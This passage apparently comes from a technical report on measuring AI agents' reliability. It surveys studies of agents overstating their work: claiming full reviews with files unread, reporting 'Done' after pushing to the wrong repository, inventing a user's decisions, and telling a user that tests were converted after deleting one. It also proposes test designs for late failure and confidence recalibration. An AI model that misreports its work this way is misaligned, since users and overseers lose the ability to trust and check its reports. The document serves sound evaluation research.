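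Each task also contained one to four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that covered every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. Incomplete runs as a whole missed 57.5%, almost the same as the overclaiming runs alone. The extra misses therefore come from the unread files. The false claim causes harm later, when a reader who would have checked the remaining files sees no reason to.

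In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, helper agents that take on part of the work. Requiring them increased the share of runs that covered every file. But depending on the model, 83–100% of the reviews that still had gaps did not mention those gaps.

The tasks were deliberately hard, with many files and with defects whose evidence was spread across several of them. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims, so the 80.4% figure doesn't generalize to all agents' work.

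### How often it happens in ordinary use

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, looked for the same problem in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers had agreed to share, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. A language model judged whether the agent had *oversold* its work, meaning that the agent's messages would give a reasonable user a materially better impression of the work than the evidence in the log supported.

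The study's headline figure of around 2% for severe overselling applies to SWE-chat, where the rate was 1.8%. The rate was 0.1% in Transluce's own sessions and about 1% across both collections. Overselling of any degree was far more common, at 34.7% in SWE-chat and 5.7% in Transluce's sessions.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and gave the judge one severe example and one milder one. In the severe example, an agent had to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each one and saved them all as the user's decisions. In the milder example, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. It had good reason to think the link was there,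 and the user could easily check.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked each claim in 435 work reports, also from SWE-chat, against the log up to that point. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated what the agent's work had achieved.

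Many of the overstatements accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request hadn't changed. Another reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that had tested the previous version. A reviewer who saw the passing tests or the health check could easily have accepted the agent's report. Once a user objected to a claim, sorting it out took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of agent time.

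The table shows why the published rates range from about 80% to below 1%.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading about unread files | Runs with unread files | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading about unread files | All runs | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | Work reports | 37.2% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Any overselling | Sessions | 34.7% |
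| Transluce, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | Sessions | 1.8% |
| Transluce, own sessions | Any overselling | Sessions | 5.7% |
| Transluce, own sessions | Severe overselling | Sessions | 0.1% |

**The denominator** greatly affects the error rate. The 80.4% figure excludes every run in which the agent read all the files. Longer reports also have more chances to contain an error. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from these reports, and its scores imply that about 20% of the claims were unfaithful, roughly half the rate for whole reports.

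Transluce's severity requirement explains most of the difference between the two studies of SWE-chat. Without it, Transluce's rate is close to that of Yang and colleagues. The match is partly a coincidence, because Transluce's judge examined every message in a session, while Yang and colleagues examined one report per session but counted more kinds of error, such as an unsupported explanation of a bug.

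**The task and the user** matter too. The same judge with the same instructions found six times as much overselling in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. The two collections differ in users, projects and probably models, and nobody has worked out which difference matters most.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. Inaccurate reports of the agent's own work featured in 22.6% of these episodes, which is not a rate per session. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent, so false reports may not have become more common overall.

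### Success claimed without progress, and success never reported

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how close agents were to finishing when they made false claims, which is hard to tell from coding logs. The agents worked in simulated homes on tasks such as turning on a lamp. They saw only images from their own viewpoint and got no message about whether an action had worked. They had to end each of 1,000 episodes with a report such as "success" or "fail", which a script compared with the true state of the home.

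For the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65–88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object. Some of these agents may have made an ordinary mistake, because in the simplest tasks a single click on the wrong object leaves progress at zero. Others may have used "success" as a default way to end the episode, although "fail" was also available. The results don't show which explanation applies.

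Some models had the opposite problem and didn't report success when they reached the goal. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving until its steps ran out. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal about as often (40.4% of episodes, against InternVL's 39.9%), but it both reached the goal and correctly reported it in 37.1% of episodes, against InternVL's 17.4%. A benchmark that required a correct report and published only that score would make InternVL look about half as capable, when the difference was almost entirely in reporting. GPT-6 Astra's tendency not to call customer-service tasks complete may be a milder version of the same problem.

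### An improvement in every cycle

Some agents have no natural finishing point and may work on a website or product for weeks, making a change in each cycle and reporting whether it helped. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested such reports by having an agent edit a website's signup pages. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated how many visitors would sign up after each change.

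In all 54 cycles, the agent claimed that its change would increase signups, but in 56% of them signups stayed the same or fell. These claims were forecasts, made before anyone had measured the results, and an agent told to improve a page will naturally explain why its edit should help. Because the forecasts were always positive, they couldn't help anyone choose which changes to keep.

Park and Choi compared three ways of making that choice, each in three series of six cycles. If the gate (the rule for accepting changes) rejected a change, the harness restored the previous version. The starting pages produced 33 signups on average.

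| Who decides | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Best signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model as judge | 40% | 63% | 100 | 87 |
| Measured signups | 0% | 100% | 113 | 113 |

The result in the last row is partly true by definition, because that gate accepts a change only when signups rise. The other rows show how an agent can report progress while its results get worse. In one series, the agent reported six improvements in a row. The first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104, but signups fell to 91 after the agent added customer praise and an email box, which are standard ways to attract signups.

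The judge read the full text of the pages, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject changes by default. It still accepted four of the ten unhelpful changes and rejected three of the eight helpful ones. These are too few cases to show that it did better than chance.

In a second task, the goal was to meet five requirements that anyone could check on the page, such as having an email field and exactly three steps. The same judge made no errors on this task, so it could evaluate changes well when the page contained the answer. The agent's claims were still uninformative, since half of its changes did nothing to help meet the requirements.

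This was a pilot with one agent model and three repetitions per condition, so the exact rates may not replicate. Park and Choi also changed their definition of a false improvement after registering it. The original definition covered only changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition none of the three gates on the signup task accepted a false improvement. The simulator also penalised large pages and rewarded removing email verification, so some of the judge's "errors" might have been good decisions for a real business.

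### Why agents make these claims

Smyth and colleagues favour the explanation that **training rewards apparent completion**. Claiming to have read every file is much less work than reading them. If the grader sees only the agent's report during training, a false claim earns the same reward as a true one, and an honest admission may earn less. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so training never taught them to distinguish doing the work from reporting it. Tang and colleagues also suspect that rewards favour reports of completion, but neither group tested the idea.

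The most direct support for this explanation comes from OpenAI's account of an earlier model, o3, which Smyth and colleagues cite. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it reduced those claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The explanation could still be right, because a model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it skipped part of a feasible one.

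**Evidence the agent cannot see** is a better explanation for the signup experiment, where nothing on the page showed how the simulator would respond. In a similar test, Chen and colleagues told agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, so missing information had probably caused some of them. But its rate of completed and correctly reported tasks rose by only 0.9 points, and more of its episodes ended without any report. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by just 3.6 points. Missing information can't explain most of the false claims on OverclaimBench, because an agent that works alone has its own record of the files it opened. An agent that uses subagents may see only their summaries, which could be one reason delegation didn't make the reports more honest.

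**Carelessness** could explain some of the smaller errors. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of fourteen. But an agent that loses track should sometimes understate its work too. OverclaimBench can't detect understatement, because it puts every complete review in one category regardless of what the report claims. Carelessness doesn't explain a session that Zhang describes, in which an agent deleted a failing test that it couldn't convert to a new format. The agent noted the deletion in its private reasoning, then told the user that the tests had been converted.

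These causes can operate together, and a team can look for them in its stored runs. If a model falsely claimed full coverage, the team can give it the context it had at the end of the run and ask which files it never opened. If the model can't name them, it had probably lost track. If it names them correctly, it had the information for an accurate report, and the reward for appearing finished is the more likely cause.

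## Designing tests that catch collapse late in a task

Suppose the migration agent copies every order correctly, then deletes the old database at step 280 of 300. At step 285, a clean-up script removes last month's orders from the new one. A pass rate counts this as one failure, just as it would for an agent that never opened either database. Checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of the step limit fall at steps 75, 150 and 225, when the work is still sound and a confident report is accurate. The team sees nothing more until the check at step 300 fails, so they can't tell whether the agent ever noticed the missing orders.

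A *late collapse* is a failure that sets in after a run has gone well for most of its length. To catch one, a test has to record when each run fails and what the agent reports around that time. The test also needs a baseline, because long tasks fail more often than short ones even if the last steps are no riskier than the first.

### What constant risk looks like

Suppose each step has the same chance h of ruining the run, and the agent can't repair the damage. The chance of getting through n steps is then

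(1 − h)ⁿ

If an agent has the same 0.5% chance of failing at each step (h = 0.5%), it succeeds on 61% of 100-step tasks, 37% of 200-step tasks and 22% of 300-step tasks. A chart of these success rates looks like a collapse even though the risk per step never rises.

Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the same formula, with human working time in place of steps, fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. The formula gives each agent a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, also called its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of one-day tasks would complete 25% of two-day tasks. The formula also predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32.

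*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the task length at which agents succeeded 80% of the time was a quarter to a sixth of the length at which they succeeded 50% of the time. That is shorter than a constant risk of failure would predict. Success fell faster than predicted over short tasks and more slowly over long ones, as if the risk of failure dropped the longer an agent worked.

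As Ord points out, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk of failure per step appear to fall during a run, even if it is constant on each task. Suppose the risk per step is 0.1% on half the tasks and 1% on the other half. Average success is 64% at 100 steps. If every task had the same constant risk, success at 200 steps would be the square of that, or 40%, but it is actually 48%. The average risk among surviving runs falls from 0.55% per step at the start to 0.16% after 300 steps, because most of the runs on hard tasks have failed by then. This fall could hide a real rise in risk late in each run.

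Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a curve of the kind METR fits can't distinguish tasks with constant risk from tasks whose risk rises during the run.

Repeated runs provide more information. In the mixed example, the chance that two runs of the same 100-step task both succeed is 48%, the same as the success rate on 200-step tasks. These figures match for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, if the risk is constant within each task and the mixture is the same at both lengths. If the risk rises during a run, two successful 100-step runs are more likely than one successful 200-step run.

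When Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data, the results for five frontier models in an earlier release suggested rising risk. In a later release, the result depended on how the human completion times were obtained. A pattern that suggests rising risk can also appear if human time is a loose measure of difficulty. Telling the two explanations apart requires experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

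### Survival curves and time limits

A more direct method is to record when each run fails and apply *survival analysis*, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. For an agent, the failure time is the point after which the run can no longer pass. The *hazard* is the risk of failing in one part of the task among the runs that have survived until then:

hazard in part j = failures in part j / runs that started part j

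Multiplying the survival chances (one minus the hazard) of all parts so far gives the *survival curve*, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate when calculated this way.

The table shows 100 invented runs by each of two agents. It divides the work into five equal parts instead of counting steps, because the same work may take 200 steps in one run and 300 in another.

| Part | Timed out (each agent) | A: failed | A: hazard | A: surviving | B: failed | B: hazard | B: surviving |
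|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 90% | 2 of 100 | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 of 90 | 10% | 81% | 2 of 98 | 2% | 96% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 of 80 | 10% | 73% | 3 of 95 | 3% | 93% |
| 4 | 3 | 7 of 70 | 10% | 66% | 6 of 90 | 7% | 87% |
| 5 | 4 | 6 of 60 | 10% | 59% | 27 of 81 | 33% | 58% |

Each agent passes 50 of its 100 runs, so the pass rate doesn't show how they differ. Agent A's risk of failure is constant throughout the task. Agent B is much less likely to fail until the last fifth of the work, when a third of its remaining runs fail.

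Ten runs of each agent reached the time limit without failing or finishing. Statisticians call such runs *censored*, because we know only that they had not failed by the time limit. The team counts each one among the runs that started a part, then leaves it out of the counts for later parts. If the team counted timeouts as failures instead, agent A's hazard would appear to climb from 10% to 17%, and the team would wrongly report a late collapse.

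The calculation assumes that runs that time out would have been no more likely to fail than the others. That is doubtful for agents, since a run is often slow because the agent is struggling. A team can check this assumption by letting a sample of timed-out runs continue past the limit.

Time limits can also keep a test from observing late collapse. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit. Of the 660 unresolved runs it classified, 518 were still in progress when time ran out, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1 depending on the model. Most of those runs never reached the late part of the task, so they can't show whether agents collapse there.

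Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs of a waiting game. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the run or keep waiting for two. Overall, agents took the marshmallow at the first step in 6% of runs, and the risk of taking it was low after that. But the pooled curve hid three patterns. The risk was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, highest at the start for several other models, and had a second peak late in the run for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small. A team should therefore plot each model separately.

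These patterns may not carry over to real work. An agent takes the marshmallow by open choice at a known moment, but it may damage a database without noticing. The odds of taking the marshmallow also depended heavily on the prompt, and were almost nine times as high when the agent played a child as when it played an adult.

### The same task at several lengths

If a team can't tell at which step each run failed, it can lengthen the task and compare the success rates with those that a constant risk of failure per step would predict. Mittal (2026) did this in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* with nine models, most of them now old. In the task most like real agent work, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. The last column shows the constant-risk prediction for 16 steps, which is the square of the 8-step success rate.

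| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Predicted for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs. Even with so few runs, constant risk doesn't easily explain Qwen's steep drop. The 95% interval for its 8-step result is 62% to 96%. If risk were constant, that range implies at least 39% at 16 steps, but the interval for the 16-step result only goes up to 38%. GPT-4o-mini's last two figures fit the constant-risk prediction well.

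Across all four kinds of task, a constant risk of failure best described how success declined with task length in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped.

Mittal also reports that the risk rises within runs, citing a fall in the share of correct steps from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But agents rarely recovered after an error, so many of the late steps came from runs that had already gone wrong. Even if the risk stayed at 5% per step, the share of correct steps in a 30-step run with no recovery would fall further, from 76% in the first third to 27% in the last. A test for rising risk therefore has to count, at each step, only the runs that were correct up to that point.

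How a task is lengthened also matters. Wang, Bai and colleagues distinguish adding necessary steps inside a task from joining several independent tasks together in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks lengthened in these ways across four domains. Success held up or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early in web tasks and later in database and operating-system tasks.

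Joining two tasks into one run gives a clearer baseline than adding steps to a single task. If an agent completes each of two separate tasks 90% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it should complete both 81% of the time. A lower figure suggests that doing both in one run hurts performance. A drop after adding steps is more difficult to interpret, because the new steps may be harder than the original ones.

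Comparing different tasks of different lengths is weaker still. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) grouped 396 tasks by human working time and concluded that success falls faster than constant risk predicts. In one example, Qwen3 30B passed 76% of tasks of up to five minutes. The paper treats tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long, which predicts a 33% pass rate, and the model passed only 22%. But those tasks are at least six times as long. A factor of six predicts 19%, slightly below the model's actual result, so the conclusion depends on the assumed ratio.

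### Detecting incoherent tool use

Khanal and colleagues also looked for the moment at which an agent's behaviour breaks down, which they call a *meltdown*. Their detector looks at the last five tool calls. If pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i, the entropy of the window is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when all five calls use the same tool and rises as the calls spread over more tools. The detector raises an alarm when entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

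| Last five calls | Entropy | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| run, run, run, run, run | 0 | No |
| search, fetch, search, fetch, search | 0.97 | No |
| list files, read, write, run, read | 1.92 | Yes |

A window of five calls can exceed the threshold only if it includes at least four different tools. The alarm therefore never goes off for an agent stuck repeating one command, but it can go off for an agent working normally, such as one that finds a file, reads it, fixes it and tests the fix.

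This may explain the study's most surprising result. On the longest tasks, the alarm rate was highest for DeepSeek V3 (19%) and MiniMax M2.5 (13%), which also had the two best partial-credit scores. Khanal and colleagues think that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral into repeated calls with slightly different arguments. But repeated calls to one tool lower the entropy. Strong models may instead use more tools in their normal work.

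Tool use might still give an early warning if the detector also checked each call's arguments and results. Before relying on any such detector, a team should compare its alarm rates at the same step in successful and failed runs of the same task, because an alarm that is equally common in both has no value as a warning.

### Partial credit and false finishes

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gives partial credit for subtasks, and most of the credit comes from hidden tests with harder inputs than the examples the agent can see. Of 782 runs, 50 passed with a score of at least 0.95, and another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95. A pass rate would count those 90 runs as failures, just like the 241 that scored below 0.05.

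A near miss isn't necessarily a late collapse, though. The grader runs only after the agent has stopped, so a score of 0.90 could come from a mistake in the last minute or from one in the first ten minutes that only the hidden tests exposed. To find out which, a team could save the environment every few steps and run the same grader on each copy. A score that rises to 0.95 and then falls to 0.60 is direct evidence of a collapse and shows when it happened.

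Li and colleagues also looked for *false finishes*, in which an agent stops by itself with most of the work done but hidden checks still failing. They found 14 among 124 unresolved runs that ended before the time limit. The other 110 had lower scores. Some of those agents may have given up, while others may have wrongly believed that they were finished. The 11% rate therefore doesn't show how often agents were wrong when they chose to stop.

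The count of 14 also depends heavily on one task, which produced half of the false finishes. Seven models stopped on it with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left, and they may all have missed the same hidden requirement. A team should therefore report false finishes by task and check that the instructions state everything the hidden tests check.

### Altered environments and forged success messages

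Testers can create problems on purpose rather than wait for agents to fail naturally, which is slow and doesn't show whether an agent would notice a problem it didn't cause. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) pairs 519 tasks on seven websites with altered versions that keep the instruction and the required final state the same. Some altered sites had slow responses or misleading records. Others displayed a forged success message after an action that had changed nothing on the server.

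A fair alteration must be the same every time, resemble a problem that happens on real websites, and mainly test one skill. The agent must also be able to detect it and work around it in a limited number of extra actions. Otherwise, a failure would show only that the test had made the task impossible.

The alterations lowered the success rates of six agents by 23 percentage points on average. People were less affected. On a subset of 140 tasks, their success rate fell by 10 points on the first attempt and by 6 points when they repeated the task.

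Forged success messages caused many of the agents' failures. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online order, received a forged confirmation and ended the run at step 5 without checking the order's status. It had passed the same task on the unaltered site. Across the six agents, 70% of the 504 runs with forged messages failed. The forgeries didn't cause all of these failures, because the agents failed about 44% of all tasks even on unaltered sites.

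On the altered sites, an agent's decision to stop was also poor evidence of success. Depending on the agent, 54–85% of the runs it ended as finished had failed. These aren't all false claims of success, because Yin and colleagues counted every use of the completion action, including any in runs where the agent admitted that something had gone wrong.

This benchmark limited runs to 40 actions, so it doesn't test long tasks directly. But a team can use the same method in a longer run and choose when the forged message appears.

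### A protocol for late collapse

A team can combine these designs in one test. The migration, with one order-copying job in each module, serves as the example.

The team prepares versions of the migration with 5, 10, 20 and 40 modules and runs each version many times. Every version has the same set-up and the same final clean-up, which carry a risk of their own, so simple squaring doesn't apply. If the risk per module is constant,

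S(40)/S(20) = (S(20)/S(10))²

where S(m) is the success rate with m modules. If the agent completes 90% of the 10-module runs and 80% of the 20-module runs, constant risk predicts 63% for 40 modules. A result of 40% would show that something gets worse with length. A hazard table by module then shows whether the later modules are riskier or whether every module is riskier in a longer run.

The order of the modules should be randomized where the work allows it. Otherwise, the hazard might rise at the end only because the last modules are harder. If the same module fails more often in nineteenth place than in third, its position affects whether it fails.

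The team next plants faults in some of the 20-module runs. In one group, the copying tool leaves out fifty orders in module 2 but returns a false success message. In a second group, it does this in module 18, and a third group has no fault. The old database stays available, so the agent can find the missing orders with a simple count and copy them again. The step limit must leave enough time to repair the late fault. Because an agent has far longer to notice the early fault, the team should compare how many agents notice each fault within, say, 30 steps, as well as by the end of the run.

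Early faults matter even in a test for late collapse, because their damage often stays hidden. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the failure usually became visible long after the fault had entered. Human labels can also be late, since in 37 of the 88 runs with a human-labelled decisive mistake, the analysis placed the original fault before that mistake. An apparent collapse in the last tenth of a run may therefore be the result of an earlier fault.

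The team asks for the reports after the run, giving the model only the context it had at each checkpoint. If the limit is 300 steps, the team could ask for a report every 25 steps up to step 225 and every 5 steps after that, for 24 reports per run. The question must not tell the model how close the end is, unless the agent also had that information during the run.

To align the reports with the failure, the team has to find the step where it happened. In the migration, a script can check every saved copy for the first step at which no complete set of orders exists. Where no script can do this, the team can narrow the search by restarting the agent ten times from the middle of the last 30 steps. If none of those attempts succeeds, the failure probably came earlier, and if some do, it came later. About five rounds of this, each halving the range, narrow 30 steps to one. Because the restarts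 begin near the end of the task, the whole search takes about as many steps as two or three full runs.

Some runs have no single moment of failure. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault in more than a quarter of their runs, so the team should treat the earliest fault that made success impossible as the point of failure and record the others separately. It should also separate timeouts and harness crashes from the agent's own failures. In some of the runs described earlier, the coordinator crashed and the harness issued the final answer. Most of those runs were originally labeled as another agent's failure.

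The final check stays hidden from the agent but tests only what the instructions require. It must pass a correct reference solution and fail an agent that does nothing. It must also recheck early work, since a cleanup at step 285 can destroy what module 1 produced.

### Two scores for the reports

The first score is *late reassurance*, the share of failed runs that the agent still reports as on track at a given point from 75% onward:

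late reassurance at x = failed runs reported as on track at x / all failed runs

The team computes it at 75%, 90% and 100% of the step limit, carrying forward the last report of any run that stops early. Here, "on track" means a stated confidence of at least 70%.

The second score is *warning time*, the number of steps between the first lowered report and the failure:

warning time = step of failure − step of first lowered report

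A report counts as lowered if it and the next report (if there is one) are at least 20 points below the agent's highest earlier report. A negative warning time means the agent became less confident only after the run was lost. The team should set these thresholds in advance.

The table shows five invented failed runs. Run A is the late deletion from the start of this section, and run C is the original migration, which was lost at step 60.

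| Run | Failed at step | Report at 75% | Report at 90% | Report at 100% | First lowered at step | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 285 | 90% | 90% | 90% | Never | None |
| B | 290 | 85% | 40% | 30% | 270 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 295 | −235 |
| D | 150 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 125 | 25 |
| E | 288 | 80% | 80% | 40% | 290 | −2 |

Late reassurance is 80% at the 75% mark, 60% at the 90% mark and 20% at the end. At the 90% mark, the agent reported runs A, C and E as on track, but only the report on C was a mistake, because A and E could still have succeeded. The team should therefore also give the score for just the runs that had already failed at each checkpoint. At the 90% mark, those are runs C and D, and the score is 50% because the agent reported C as on track.

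The median warning time is −2 steps, counting run A, which had no warning, as the worst result. Excluding run A would raise the median to 9 steps and make the agent look better for missing a failure completely.

Both scores need a comparison with successful runs of the same task at the same steps. An agent that lowers its confidence at step 50 of every run will have long warning times and no late reassurance, but its warnings will be useless. In practice, Claude Opus 4.5 lost more confidence on SWE-bench Pro in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed.

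### How many runs the test needs

Late collapses are uncommon, so a test with many runs can still contain few of them. If 20 of 100 runs collapse late, the 95% interval for the collapse rate is 13% to 29%. The scores are less precise because they depend only on the 20 collapses. If the agent still reported 12 of those runs as on track at the 90% mark, late reassurance is 60%, with an interval from 39% to 78%. Even if the agent had lowered its confidence in all 20, the true share it misses could be as high as 16%.

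Reducing the margin to 10 points either way requires about 92 collapses. At the same collapse rate, that means 460 runs, or 1,840 hours of agent time at four hours per migration. These figures also depend on the runs being independent, so a team that repeats a few tasks many times should again resample whole tasks.

Planting faults greatly reduces the number of runs a test needs, because every run that reaches the fault provides a case. If agents notice 60% of early faults and 40% of late ones, a team needs about 97 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could start with 100 runs in each group and add a smaller group of unaltered runs to measure false alarms. Only unaltered runs can show how often the agent causes a late collapse by itself, so a precise estimate of that rate still takes hundreds of them.

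## Correcting reports with a model's track record

At step 150 of the migration, the agent writes "90% confident". A company that has stored the agent's earlier runs can look up how often the agent succeeded after saying 90% at that point. If it succeeded 45% of the time, 45% is a better estimate than 90%. Replacing the stated number this way is called recalibration. It requires a record of past reports and outcomes, but no access to the model's internals.

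### Building the record and testing the correction

Each report gets its own entry:

| Field | Entry for the migration |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, with its settings |
| Harness | Version, tools and limit of 300 steps |
| Task type | Database migration |
| Checkpoint | Step 150 |
| Question | Exact wording of the request for a report |
| Raw report | 90% |
| Outcome | Failed the final check |
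| Ending | Agent finished by itself, with no human help |

The team fits the correction on older runs and applies it unchanged to later ones. It then compares the Brier scores of three forecasts for the later runs: the agent's raw report, the corrected report, and a constant forecast equal to the older runs' success rate. If the corrected report doesn't score better than the constant forecast, the agent's number adds nothing and the team should use the success rate.

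Testing on later runs is stricter than testing on a random sample, because later runs include whatever has changed since the fitting. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, show how much easier a random sample can be. They used 1,065 questions from seven datasets to correct the confidence of Laya, which is not an agent but a model that picks an answer from a list of options. The average ECE over four groups of questions fell from 0.143 to 0.073 when they tested on random fifths of the data, but only to 0.099 when they tested on a dataset left out of the fitting. They repeated both tests on 33 versions of the model, and the correction helped 31 in the random test but only 21 in the stricter one.

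### Shifting the log-odds

Subtracting a fixed number of points from every report soon gives impossible values, since taking 31 points off a report of 20% leaves −11%. A correction on the scale of *log-odds* avoids this. The log-odds of a probability p are

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, with no upper or lower limit. The simplest correction adds a constant b:

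L(corrected) = L(report) + b

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, from the study of stated confidence described earlier, make a good example. The agent succeeded on 27% of tasks. A quarter of the way through its runs, mean confidence was 58%, so the shift is

b = L(0.27) − L(0.58) = −0.995 − 0.323 ≈ −1.32

A report of 80% has log-odds of 1.386. The shift reduces that to 0.07, which is a probability of 52%.

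Three quarters of the way through, mean confidence had fallen to 17%. The agent was now too pessimistic on average, and the shift changes sign:

b = L(0.27) − L(0.17) = −0.995 + 1.586 ≈ +0.59

The same report of 80% now becomes 88%. (Matching the two averages this way is approximate, because the log-odds scale is curved. With the individual reports, a team would search for the b that makes the mean corrected report exactly 27%.)

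A single correction for the whole model would therefore be wrong. If the team applied the early shift to the late reports, an average report of 17% would become 5%, making the agent's pessimism worse. Lin and colleagues found the same problem when scoring reports. Averaging checkpoints together hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

The correction has to depend on the model too. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated their confidence over five turns of a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell significantly, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not change significantly.

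### Why 88% is still the wrong answer

Adding a constant corrects the average but assumes that the differences between reports are accurate. At the 75% checkpoint, where Claude's AUROC was 0.52, those differences carried almost no information, so neither 80% nor 88% is a sensible estimate.

*Platt scaling*, which John Platt published in 1999, adds a second number, the slope a:

L(corrected) = a × L(report) + b

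The team chooses a and b to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, which is ordinary logistic regression with one input. A slope of 1 produces the simple shift. A slope between 0 and 1 moves the reports closer together, and a slope of 0 replaces every report with the success rate.

AUROC gives a rough idea of the slope to expect. Suppose the log-odds of the reports follow a bell curve in both successful and failed runs, with the same standard deviation s. Then

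a = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / s

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The table uses s = 1, which is an assumption, since the spread of Claude's reports isn't published on this scale.

| Checkpoint | Mean confidence | AUROC | 80% after a shift alone | Slope | 80% after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 0.62 | 52% | 0.43 | 37% |
| 50% | 37% | 0.52 | 72% | 0.07 | 30% |
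| 75% | 17% | 0.52 | 88% | 0.07 | 31% |

By the middle of the run, the best estimate of the probability of success is close to 27% whatever the agent reports. Even the larger slope at the first checkpoint may be luck, because with 27 successes in 100 runs, an AUROC of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.065.

In a live harness, nobody knows a run's final length, so the team has to organise the record by step number or share of the limit instead. The success rate in the formula must then come from the runs that were still going at that step, because the correction will apply only to runs that get that far.

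Platt scaling can also fail badly on a small record. If every success has a higher report than every failure, as with the "Ranker" in the first section's ten runs, the best-fitting slope is infinite and every corrected report becomes 0% or 100%. In Khan and Misri's data, a standard fitting routine reached a slope of 79,820 in one small group. The usual protection is to penalize slopes far from a chosen value, such as the slope for all task types together.

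### Isotonic regression and how many runs it takes

Platt scaling always produces a smooth curve of one shape. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher report should never lead to a lower corrected value. It starts from the actual success rate at each reported value and merges neighbouring values wherever the higher report has the lower success rate.

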